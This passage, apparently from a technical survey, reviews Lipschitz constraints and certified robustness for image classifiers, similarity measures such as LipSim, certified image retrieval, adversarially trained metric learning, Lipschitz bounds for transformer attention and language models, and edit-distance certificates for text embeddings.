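The improvement is largest at the largest radius, where it exceeds 11 points. Both rows use the same network, so this is good evidence that the extra images help. With those images, increasing the network's size is useful again, and doubling it to 512 million parameters improves the results at every radius. The comparison does rely on data from outside CIFAR-10, though, because the classifier that filtered the images was trained on 940 million other photographs.

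Generated images seem to improve certified accuracy less than real ones do. The generated set contains about a million images and makes the training data 21 times as large, or 4.4 doublings. At five points per doubling, certified accuracy at 36/255 would rise by 22 points, but it rose by 6. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and the gains shrink as it approaches that limit. On ImageNet, generated images added 3.1 points to BRONet's certified accuracy.

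More data doesn't raise certified accuracy if the limit on L loosens at the same time. LiST ends up with a larger L when it trains on more images. On CIFAR-10, going from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised its clean accuracy from 77.4% to 86.9% but lowered its certified accuracy from 37.6% to 25.8%.

### Constraints that cost little or no accuracy

A mild constraint can improve accuracy on unperturbed images. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018), Henry Gouk and colleagues capped the norm of each layer during training. They reported higher test accuracy than with other common ways of preventing overfitting, especially when training data was scarce. They aimed to improve generalisation, and their caps were much looser than certification requires.

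The 1-Lipschitz network with 93.2% clean accuracy is stronger evidence, because its limit is as strict as any certified network's. An ordinary convolutional network in the same paper scores about 94%, so the constraint and the architectural changes it requires lower accuracy by about one point. This agrees with the mathematical result that dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves its answers unchanged. However, none of the 1-Lipschitz network's predictions are certified against perturbations of size 36/255.

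None of these experiments shows useful certified accuracy without a loss of clean accuracy under otherwise equal conditions. The largest LipNeXt comes closest, on CIFAR-10, but it uses about 50 times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 whose clean accuracy it nearly matches, plus a million generated images.

### Larger changes, other norms and new classes

The benchmark radii exclude many harmless changes to a picture. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by two levels changes it by 2√3072/255, or about 0.43, in the ℓ2 norm, which is just beyond the largest of the three usual radii. Moving the camera slightly or cropping the picture typically causes a far larger change. A network with high certified accuracy may still classify these changed images correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

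An l2 certificate gives a weaker guarantee in the l-infinity norm. If every colour value changes by at most one level (1/255), the l2 length of the change is at most 55.4/255 on CIFAR-10, which is less than 72/255. The largest LipNeXt therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 68.6% at an l-infinity budget of 1/255. A budget of 2/255 corresponds to an l2 length of 110.9/255, slightly more than the largest radius in the tables.

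On ImageNet, even the result at a radius of 1 doesn't cover changing every value by one level, which has an l2 length of 1.52. Still, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converting the l2 guarantees of randomized smoothing has produced state-of-the-art l-infinity certificates.

Classification scores are also weak evidence of how well an embedding would work on classes it wasn't trained for. A CIFAR-10 classifier has to separate dogs from cats, but its training doesn't require it to separate two breeds of dog. It could place both breeds at the same point and still have perfect certified accuracy. The margin in a search for one of the breeds would then be zero, so no value of L could produce a certificate.

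Most benchmarks also test the embedding and the last layer only as a unit. Khan and colleagues separate them by training the same embedding network with and without a Lipschitz penalty and combining each version with three kinds of classifier. When the classifier is the same, any difference between the two versions must come from the penalty.

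## Experiments on image retrieval and similarity

### The same network with and without a penalty

Khan and colleagues use random noise to penalise stretching. For each training image x, the program adds Gaussian noise to get a neighbour y. Any amount by which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² exceeds L²‖x − y‖² goes into the training loss, with a target of L = 0.032. The embedding f is a small convolutional network that outputs 16 numbers for an MNIST image and 64 for a CIFAR-10 or Imagenette image. After training it, the group froze its weights and compared three classifiers that use its vectors: a linear layer, a support vector machine (SVM) and a prototype classifier with one prototype image per class. Their clean accuracies were:

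| Classifier | Penalty | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 98.2% | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| Linear | Yes | 98.4% | 76.3% | 65.2% |
| SVM | No | 98.3% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| SVM | Yes | 98.5% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Prototypes | No | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Prototypes | Yes | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, but it reduced accuracy by two to three points on CIFAR-10 and eight to ten on Imagenette. The Imagenette training set has only 9,469 images, and the penalised network learned more slowly on it, so longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

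The evidence that the penalty improves robustness is strong only for MNIST. Under an l-infinity attack that could change every pixel by 0.20, the penalised network with prototypes kept 52.9% accuracy, while every network without the penalty fell to almost zero. The same combination was also the most robust of the six on CIFAR-10 under this kind of attack. Khan's group also ran an attack that searches for the smallest l2 change that alters the answer. For the prototype classifier, the penalty raised the average size of that change from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST, but only from 0.387 to 0.414 on Imagenette, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed at 0.194.

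None of these figures is a certificate, and stronger attacks might lower them, since the l-infinity attack started from only one random point per image. The group also report that in preliminary experiments they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the quantity the attack was meant to increase, which weakened the attack and made the network look much more robust than it was.

The choice of classifier also affected robustness. On MNIST without the penalty, the average change that altered the answer was 0.91 for the linear layer and the SVM, but 1.57 for the prototypes. All three use the same frozen embedding, with the same L, so the difference must come from how each classifier divides the embedding space.

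In these experiments, the weight of the penalty mattered more than the target L. Targets of 0 and 0.032 gave nearly identical training curves, and targets above about 0.7 had almost no effect because ordinary training already met them. The next table shows the results as the group increased the weight. "Stretch" is the average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/‖x − y‖ over the noisy neighbours.

| Weight | MNIST stretch | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 stretch | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Imagenette stretch | Imagenette accuracy |
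|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 98.5% | 0.200 | 78.1% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| 10 | 0.028 | 98.3% | 0.081 | 75.5% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
| 100 | 0.021 | 98.1% | 0.034 | 67.0% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the stretch about sixfold lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. On Imagenette, reducing it by a factor of about 4.5 lowered clean accuracy by 46 points.

An attacker can stretch distances much more than random noise does. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network were linear, with 3,072 inputs and 64 outputs. Random noise would grow by a factor of about √(s₁² + … + s₆₄²)/√3072, where the sᵢ are the singular values. For a given average stretch, the largest singular value is smallest when all 64 are equal, and it is then √(3072/64), or about 6.9, times the average. An average stretch of 0.081 therefore implies a stretch of at least 0.56 in the worst direction, more than 17 times the target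 of 0.032. A real network is only roughly linear over the length of the noise, but the calculation shows why a low average stretch on noisy neighbours does not show that L is low.

### A similarity measure with a built-in bound

Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from 20 convolutional and seven fully connected SLL layers, which guarantee that the network's L is at most 1 whatever weights it learns. They trained it to imitate DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that joins the vectors of three large networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP.

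In the first of two training stages, LipSim learned to reproduce DreamSim's vectors for ImageNet photographs without using the labels. It also learned to produce the same vectors for copies with altered brightness and colours, which reduced its reliance on colour. The second stage used the human judgements in NIGHT. Each example consists of a reference image and two variations, and people chose the variation that looked more like the reference. Random guessing would match their choice half the time.

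The table gives the share of NIGHT examples on which each embedding agreed with people, before and after l2 attacks on the reference image.

| Embedding | No attack | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
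| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

Without an attack, LipSim matched human judgments on 85.6% of the examples, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. Under an attack of size 2, LipSim still matched them on 72.2%, while DreamSim fell to 0.9%.

LipSim's advantage is small at perturbation size 0.5. DINO, which has no Lipschitz constraint, scored within a point of LipSim at that size and almost nine points higher on unperturbed images. LipSim clearly leads from size 1 upwards. DreamSim did worse under attack than either DINO or OpenCLIP alone, perhaps because an attacker can concentrate on the part of its vector that comes from CLIP.

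LipSim scores 10.6 points lower than DreamSim on unperturbed images, but the constraint may not account for the whole gap. DreamSim combines three large transformers, whereas LipSim is a single convolutional network trained to imitate it, and imitation is rarely perfect even without a constraint.

LipSim also lost accuracy on a task closer to search. Ghazanfari and colleagues classified Imagenette photographs by their ten nearest neighbours among the training images. The accuracy was 99.0% with DreamSim's vectors and 85.3% with LipSim's, even though Imagenette has only ten easily distinguished classes.

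The LipSim image search experiment is only an illustration and includes no Recall@1 figure. It uses 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and shows the nearest neighbour of several queries before and after an attack of size 2. LipSim sometimes returned a different photograph after the attack, but one similar in content to the original result.

LipSim is not clearly better than adversarial training. R-LPIPS, an earlier similarity measure by Ghazanfari's group, was adversarially trained on BAPPS, another set of human judgements. Under one l2 attack of size 1, each measure did better on the dataset it was trained on. On NIGHT, LipSim's training set, LipSim scored 80.0% and R-LPIPS 58.5%. On BAPPS, LipSim scored 60.1% and R-LPIPS 72.4%.

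### The gap between LipSim's certificates and its attack results

The second stage of LipSim's training uses a hinge loss, which requires a minimum difference between the reference's distances to the two variations. The group tried three values for this margin:

| Hinge margin | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
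| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

Raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and more than doubled certified accuracy at the largest radius. All three versions had the same limit on L, so this drop in clean accuracy comes from the loss function, as in classification.

Ghazanfari and colleagues write that they used a margin of 0.5, but the network they attacked appears to be the version with 0.2. Its clean score of 85.58% on NIGHT matches only that version's row in the table, and its clean score of 73.47% on BAPPS matches that version too. At the largest radius, 108/255 (about 0.42), the certified accuracy to compare with the attack results is therefore 11.2%, not 23.5%.

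Under an attack of size 0.5, the same network scored 82.9%. So for at least 71% of the examples, the attack failed at 0.5 even though the certified radius was below 0.42. The certificate covers 62.9% of the examples at a radius of 0.14, while the attack had to reach size 3, about 21 times as large, to lower the score to a similar level, 61.8%.

Much of this gap probably comes from the certificate. If L = 1, a perturbation of size 1 can move a vector of length 1 by at most 1, a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of at most 0.5. When the group attacked LipSim's vectors directly with perturbations of this size, the cosine distance stayed close to zero, while DreamSim's rose to about 0.6 on average. LipSim therefore seems to multiply distances by much less than 1 near real photographs, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 gives a much smaller radius than it could.

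The final division by length is one likely cause, since it shrinks distances between vectors longer than 1. As the formula for cosine similarity showed, multiplying LipSim's certified radius by the length the reference's vector had before the division still gives a valid certificate. LipSim returns a result only if that length is at least 1, so this scaling would never reduce a radius and could increase many. The SLL layers can also shrink signals passing through the network.

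Weak attacks may account for the rest. Under a second l2 attack, which adds momentum to its steps, LipSim scored 79.99% with a budget of 1 and 80.10% with a budget of 2. A perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger budget, because any perturbation allowed under the smaller one is still allowed. The attacks differ even more in the l-infinity norm. With a budget of 0.03, LipSim scored 75.3% under a standard attack but only 15.2% under a version that adapts its step size.

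The certified scores also look less impressive when compared with a program that always picks the first variation. This program ignores the reference image, so no change to the reference can alter its answer. If people chose the two variations equally often, its certified accuracy would be 50% at every radius. LipSim exceeds 50% at 36/255, but all three versions in the table are below 50% at 72/255.

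The group also trained versions of LipSim to imitate DINO or OpenCLIP alone, and the choice of teacher made little difference. With a hinge margin of 0.5, the DreamSim version had the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, but only by 0.1 points. The OpenCLIP version was slightly better at the two larger radii and reached 25.4% at 108/255.

### Product search with Gaussian averaging

Wu and colleagues measured certified Recall@1, the share of queries that return an item of the right class and have a certified radius of at least a given size. They tested RetrievalGuard, their Gaussian averaging method, on three collections: Online Products (120,053 photographs of items for sale), CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species) and CARS196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models). None of the test classes appeared in training. For Online Products, they trained on 11,318 products and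 tested on another 1,000.

The embedding is a ResNet50 with 128 outputs, scaled to length 1. The loss penalises pairs of images from the same class whose vectors are more than β − 0.2 apart, and pairs from different classes whose vectors are less than β + 0.2 apart, where β is learned during training. The group trained one version on clean images and another on noisy ones, with noise levels σ of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

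More noise made larger radii possible but lowered Recall@1 at small radii. At every noise level, the network trained on noisy photographs did better than the one trained on clean photographs. Vectors with more coordinates also gave higher certified Recall@1, which the group attribute to wider margins between items of different classes.

For vectors of length at most 1, the certified radius is 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/8), where d is the margin. Since d is at most 2, no radius in these results can exceed 2σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 1.35σ. A query could reach this limit only if its vector were identical to that of a correct item and pointed in the opposite direction to the vector of every wrong item.

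A more realistic margin is 0.4, the gap between β − 0.2 and β + 0.2 that the training loss encourages. The next table compares the two cases, assuming exact averages. The third column shows the largest possible perturbation spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

| σ | Highest possible radius | Change per colour value, in levels | Radius for a margin of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
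| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

So even at σ = 1, no query's certificate can cover a change of one level in every colour value. For a margin of 0.4, the certificate covers a uniform change of about a sixth of a level.

With σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies per image, about 14% of queries returned the right class but could not be certified, because their estimated margin was no larger than the 0.215 allowance for sampling error. With 100,000 copies, this share fell to about 4%. A million copies improved the results only slightly more.

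Averaging takes three minutes per image on a Tesla P40 graphics processor, and the program has to do it for the images in the collection as well as the query. The 1,000 test products have roughly 5,300 photographs, which would take 11 days on one such processor. A catalogue of 200 million images, the size of Wayfair's, would take over 1,100 years. Newer processors are much faster, but each averaged vector still takes 100,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The shop would also have to compute an averaged vector for every new query while the customer waits.

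Pautov and colleagues tested the same kind of averaging on classifiers that learn a new class from a few examples. If their experiments used the formula printed in the paper, which overstates the radius for classes less than 1 apart, many of their radii could be too large. Their certified accuracies therefore need recalculating before anyone compares them with those of other methods.

### Adversarial training for search

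Most attempts to make image search robust have used adversarial training, which gives no certificate but doesn't limit the choice of layers. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied it to the same three collections and to VisualPhish, a set of website screenshots. A program can use these screenshots to recognise a fake login page by its resemblance to the real one, so attackers have a motive to change the images.

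Training an embedding this way is harder than training a classifier, because the loss for one image depends on others. A typical loss compares an image, called the anchor, with a second image from the same class and a third image from a different class. Panum's group perturbed only the second image. They worried that perturbing the third could bring it too close to the anchor and make training unstable. They found each perturbation in a single step to save computation.

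The table gives Recall@1 for ResNet50 trained with a loss that compares images in pairs. The attacks have an l-infinity budget of 0.01, which means they can change each colour value by at most about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 scale.

| Collection | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
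| CARS196 | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Online Products | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
| VisualPhish | 78.2% | 35.7% | 76.8% | 56.7% |

Adversarial training lowered clean Recall@1 by one to five points. LipSim's loss was much larger, but it was measured on a different task. Under attack, the adversarially trained network kept four fifths of its Recall@1 on Online Products but about a third on CUB200. The attack used only five steps, so these figures may considerably overstate the network's robustness.

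Panum and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works by lowering the embedding's Lipschitz constant, L. As support, they prove that a small L protects a query that has a large margin, and they report an experiment on artificial two-class data in which the adversarially trained network's vectors moved much less under attack. They did not measure L for the networks in the table, so the explanation is plausible but untested on real images.

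Zhou and Patel provide more direct evidence in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, where they measured how far an attack can move an embedding vector. They used ResNet18 and a larger l-infinity budget of 8/255. Their robustness score combines ten measurements under different attacks, and higher is better. The results below are for their full method with eight attack steps during training.

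| Collection | Training | Clean Recall@1 | Robustness score | Distance the vector moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | Ordinary | 53.9% | 3.8 | 1.76 |
| CUB200 | Adversarial | 37.2% | 33.5 | 0.49 |
| CARS196 | Ordinary | 62.5% | 3.6 | 1.82 |
| CARS196 | Adversarial | 61.7% | 47.9 | 0.42 |
| Online Products | Ordinary | 62.9% | 4.0 | 1.69 |
| Online Products | Adversarial | 48.3% | 61.2 | 0.24 |

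Vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the attack moved the ordinary networks' vectors almost as far as possible. Adversarial training reduced the movement by a factor of 3.6 to 7. This is evidence that the training lowers the local Lipschitz constant, at least in the directions the attack found. These results don't give an upper bound on L, because another attack might move the vectors farther.

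Clean Recall@1 fell by about 17 points on CUB200 and 15 on Online Products, but by less than one on CARS196. These figures somewhat understate the loss from the defence, because the ordinary networks trained on randomly chosen sets of three images, while the defended ones trained on harder sets, which tends to improve clean accuracy. An ordinary CUB200 network trained with the same selection method scored 55.7%, so a fairer estimate of the loss there is 18.5 points. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that their method's high clean scores come largely from this selection.

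Using more attack steps during training increases robustness but lowers accuracy. On CUB200, two steps gave a Recall@1 of 45.2% and a robustness score of 15.2. Eight steps gave 37.2% and 33.5, and 32 steps gave 34.9% and 36.0. The extra computation beyond eight steps therefore added little robustness.

The accuracy losses in these experiments are much larger than those in Panum and colleagues' table, except on CARS196. These experiments also use an attack budget about three times as large and a smaller network, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which training method is better. In both, the accuracy lost by making search robust depends heavily on the collection and on the size of the perturbations the designer wants to withstand.

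### Embeddings that collapse

Adversarial training can also push an embedding towards a constant map, which resists attacks but is useless for search. An attack on a triplet (an anchor, an image of the same class and an image of another class) pushes the two images of the same class apart and pulls the third closer to the anchor. If these perturbed triplets are too difficult from the start, mapping every image to the same point is easier to learn than ranking the images correctly by distance.

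Zhou and Patel control the difficulty through hardness, which they define as the anchor's distance to the image of its own class minus its distance to the image of the other class. The attack stops once the hardness reaches a target. Their best schedule starts the target at −0.2, where the same-class image is still closer by 0.2, and raises it towards 0 as the loss falls. When they fixed the target at 0 from the beginning, the CUB200 network collapsed. Attacks moved its vectors by 0.000, and its clean Recall@1 was 0.8%.

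This useless network still scored 29.7 for robustness, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary network and 33.5 for the full method. Several of the attacks used in the score try to move vectors or change the ranking, and these have little effect when all the vectors coincide. This kind of robustness score is therefore meaningful only alongside clean Recall@1. Certified Recall@1 doesn't have this weakness, because a collapsed embedding has no margins to certify.

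Partial collapse is harder to notice. Zhou and Patel's method includes a loss term that keeps an image closer to its own perturbed copy than to other images of its class. On CUB200, adding this term reduced how far an attack could move a vector, from 0.78 to 0.49, but the robustness score rose only from 32.4 to 33.5, and Recall@1 fell from 38.0% to 37.2%. The smaller movement helped little because the vectors had also moved closer together. In an attack that tries to make two arbitrary images look alike, the cosine similarity was 0.57 without the term and 0.81 with it.

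The usual way to avoid collapse is to weaken the attacks during training, which limits how much robustness the network can learn. In *Collapse-Oriented Adversarial Training with Triplet Decoupling for Robust Image Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead monitor the network for signs of collapse. Before each attack, their method compares the anchors' distances to images of their own class with their distances to images of other classes, giving more weight to nearby images. If the distances suggest that the network is about to collapse, the method reverses the perturbations to make the task easier. Otherwise it attacks as usual.

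Tian and colleagues also alternate between perturbing the anchor and perturbing the two images it is compared with. When an attack perturbs all three at once, each vector moves only a little, so the network never learns to withstand a large movement in any one of them. With both changes, their method beat Zhou and Patel's by an average of 7% across ten robustness measures and the same three collections, with half as many attack steps and about 15% less training time. They also argue that the combined robustness score is unfair to some methods, and propose a different one.

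## Experiments on transformers and text embeddings

Most text embeddings come from transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and passes the sequence of vectors through layers that mix information between positions. The embedding is usually the average of the final vectors or the last of them. The mixing step, called attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form.

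### Why attention has no finite constant

Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. To get the weights for one token, the layer takes the dot product of its vector with each vector in the sequence, including itself, then exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum. Unlike a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, attention computes its matrix of weights from the input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that attention can therefore stretch the distance between two inputs by an arbitrarily large factor.

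An example with three tokens, each a single number, shows this. If the tokens are t, c and −c, the first token's weights on them are proportional to exp(t²), exp(tc) and exp(−tc). At t = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. With c = 10, raising t to 0.1 changes the weights to 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09 and raises the output to 5.8, which is 58 times the change in t.

At t = 0 the exact slope is (2c² + 1)/3, which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. It grows with the square of c because larger tokens are farther apart and make the weights change faster. Luo and colleagues attribute the lack of a Lipschitz constant to the unlimited length of the sequence, but in this example the slope grows without bound with only three tokens.

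If the inputs are bounded, the constant is finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that bounding the inputs is not very restrictive, because a finite vocabulary has a longest token vector. But the constant can still be large, since inputs between −10 and 10 allow the slope of 67. Kim's group add that each attention layer works on the output of earlier layers, so a designer has to find a separate input range for every layer.

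For bounded inputs, the constant also scales with the square root of the number of tokens, according to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), so making a text four times as long doubles the constant. In a stack of 12 layers, doubling every layer's constant multiplies the product bound by 4,096.

Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This keeps the inputs to attention in a fixed range, but it can also stretch distances. Brau and colleagues point out that the slope of layer normalisation grows without bound as the entries become equal. Software usually adds a small number ε to the variance, which limits the slope to 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001.

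### Attention with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between two tokens. In the example with c = 10 and t = 0.1, the scores become 0, −98 and −102, so the first token gives almost all its weight to itself and the output is 0.1. Distant tokens, which could move the average a lot, now get almost no weight.

To get a finite constant, the proof also requires attention to use the same learned matrix for the token it is updating and the tokens it compares with it. Attention normally multiplies their vectors by separate matrices before comparing them. Even with a shared matrix, the l2 bound grows with the number of tokens. With 64 numbers per attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel), the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the weights is about 14 for 100 tokens and 74 for 1,000.

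To measure how much constraining the Lipschitz constant worsens predictions, Kim's group trained transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The table gives the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct character, so lower is better.

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
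| Distance, shared matrix | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| Distance, divided by its Lipschitz bound | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

Switching to distances barely raised the loss at eight layers. Also dividing by the bound raised it by 0.062 compared with the dot product, so the model gave the right character about 6% less probability. Adding layers removed most of that increase, and the distance-based models trained stably at 18 layers, while the dot-product models failed beyond 10. But Kim's group divided only the attention by its bound, so the experiment doesn't give a small bound for a whole network.

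LipsFormer (Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses cosine similarity instead, which divides the vectors by their lengths so that large inputs can't produce large scores. It also replaces layer normalisation with a step that only subtracts the mean, and gives the output of each block a small weight. Dividing by length has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero, so LipsFormer needs a positive ε too. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) notes that the official code may set ε to 0, which could make a bound impossible.

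Furuya and colleagues get a constant of 1 with the method behind CPL layers, a short downhill step on a convex function. Their layer subtracts η times the weighted average from the token instead of replacing the token with it. For a token x and a fixed context of c and −c, the output is

x − ηc · tanh(cx).

The layer's slope in x lies between 1 − ηc² and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x as long as η ≤ 2/c². This holds only while the context stays fixed, but an attacker who edits a document changes the context for every token. For such changes, the proof gives only a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on the range of the inputs and the number of layers. Furuya's group also describe an anonymous 2026 paper that builds a 1-Lipschitz attention layer from a similar idea.

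Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified as robust at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Designers have used Lipschitz-constrained layers in transformers more to stabilise training than to certify robustness.

### Language models with an enforced bound

Newhouse's group, who also trained the two CIFAR-10 classifiers with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, enforced a Lipschitz bound on several language models throughout training. Their method relies on Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known spectral norm. AdamW, the usual choice, doesn't control the norm of its updates.

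With Muon, even ordinary weight decay limits the norm of each weight matrix. Each step multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη, where λ is the decay and η is the learning rate, and then adds an update with a norm of at most η. If the matrix starts with a norm of at most 1/λ, its new norm is at most (1 − λη)/λ + η = 1/λ. For λ = 0.1, the limit is 10.

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that a similar limit on each matrix holds at every training step, with an allowance for numerical error. It multiplies these limits to bound how fast a classifier's margin can change. For λ = 0.1 and ten layers, the product is at least 10¹⁰, so limiting every matrix doesn't ensure a useful robustness certificate.

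Newhouse and colleagues also designed a "soft cap" that mainly shrinks large singular values. It replaces each singular value s with p + αp³, where p = s − αs³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 stays at 0.1 to six decimal places. The program sets α at each step to be just large enough to cancel the growth that Muon's update could cause. In 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare's plays, Muon gave lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

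The transformers needed other changes. They have no layer normalisation, and they take a weighted average of each block's input and output instead of adding the two, with weight 1/N on the output in a network of N layers. They divide attention scores by the vector dimension d instead of √d, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz if every token's entries have a root mean square (RMS) of 1. Newhouse's group measure a change to the input by its RMS at the token that changes most.

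A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in held-out Shakespeare text. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline twice as deep. Another version reached 1.20 with a bound of about 6. The researchers warn that the baseline may not be well tuned, and it was trained with a different optimizer, AdamW, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. The results still show that a small transformer can work with a small bound.

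The results were much worse on internet text, where models with 145 million parameters predicted the next token. The "limit" is the largest norm allowed for each weight matrix, measured by a spectral norm rescaled for RMS lengths.

| Model | Limit | Bound on L | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
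| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

With a Lipschitz bound of 10, accuracy was little more than half the baseline's. Matching the baseline required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴ and training on four times as much text.

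### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ certifies no useful robustness, because a margin of 100 would give a radius of about 10⁻²⁶². The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

The bound doesn't show that the network is sensitive, either, because most of its size comes from multiplying worst cases. Suppose a transformer has 12 feed-forward blocks, each with two matrices at the limit of 16. By the group's formula, each block multiplies the bound by about 20, so all 12 together multiply it by about 4 × 10¹⁵. Attention increases the bound far more, because its own bound depends on the largest activations earlier layers could produce, and the bounds on those activations also multiply from layer to layer.

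Newhouse's group points to the small activations as evidence that the network operates far from the worst case. The network's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. But small activations don't imply small slopes, since a function like sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1 yet has slopes of up to 1,000. Measuring slopes at sampled inputs or attacking the network would give better evidence, but the group ran its attack experiment on its image classifiers, not these transformers.

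Even the bound of 10 guarantees little robustness to a changed word. Two unrelated token vectors with an RMS of 1 typically differ by an RMS of about 1.4, so replacing one word could change the model's scores by an RMS of about 14. Since the RMS averages over the whole vocabulary, a single score could change by much more.

### Small changes to text

For text, a small change can't be defined simply as a short distance between vectors. An attacker can change a pixel by one level out of 256, but can only replace a word with another word, which means jumping from one token vector to another. A small edit can also reverse the meaning, as when someone deletes "not" from a review, and a good embedding should change when that happens.

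Researchers measure the distance between texts by counting edits. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. A Lipschitz constant defined with either distance bounds how far the embedding can move per edit.

In *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023) proved such limits for several older embeddings. The simplest joins the token vectors end to end. If any two token vectors are at most r apart, replacing s tokens moves the embedding by at most r√s.

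They also studied TF-IDF, which has one coordinate for each word in the dictionary. The coordinate is the word's share of the document multiplied by a weight v that is larger for rarer words. For s replacements in a document of T words, they prove a limit of

4 m v_max s/T,

where m is the number of times the most frequent word occurs and v_max is the largest weight. A direct calculation gives a tighter limit. Replacing one word lowers one coordinate by at most v_max/T and raises another by at most v_max/T, so s replacements move the vector by at most √2 v_max s/T, however often words repeat.

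Search software usually scales TF-IDF vectors to length 1. If a document has 100 different words with equal weights, replacing one leaves a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, so the normalised vector moves by 0.14. With 10,000 words it moves by 0.014. Catellier's group prove a general limit on this movement, which also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the document's length. But the condition printed with their theorem would not allow even one replacement, and seems to lack a factor of T. When they replaced random words in film reviews, the movement followed the predicted trend, though an attacker could choose words that move the vector further.

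The third embedding, doc2vec, solves a small optimisation problem to find the vector that best helps to predict a document's words. Every edit changes this problem, but Catellier and colleagues prove that the solution moves by at most a constant times the number of replaced words.

The drawback of this stability is that replacing "not" in a long review barely moves its TF-IDF vector, even if the edit reverses the opinion.

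### Certificates for a number of edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies classifiers against edits to single characters. Its network looks up a vector for each character, applies a convolution and ReLU, adds up the results and computes the class scores.

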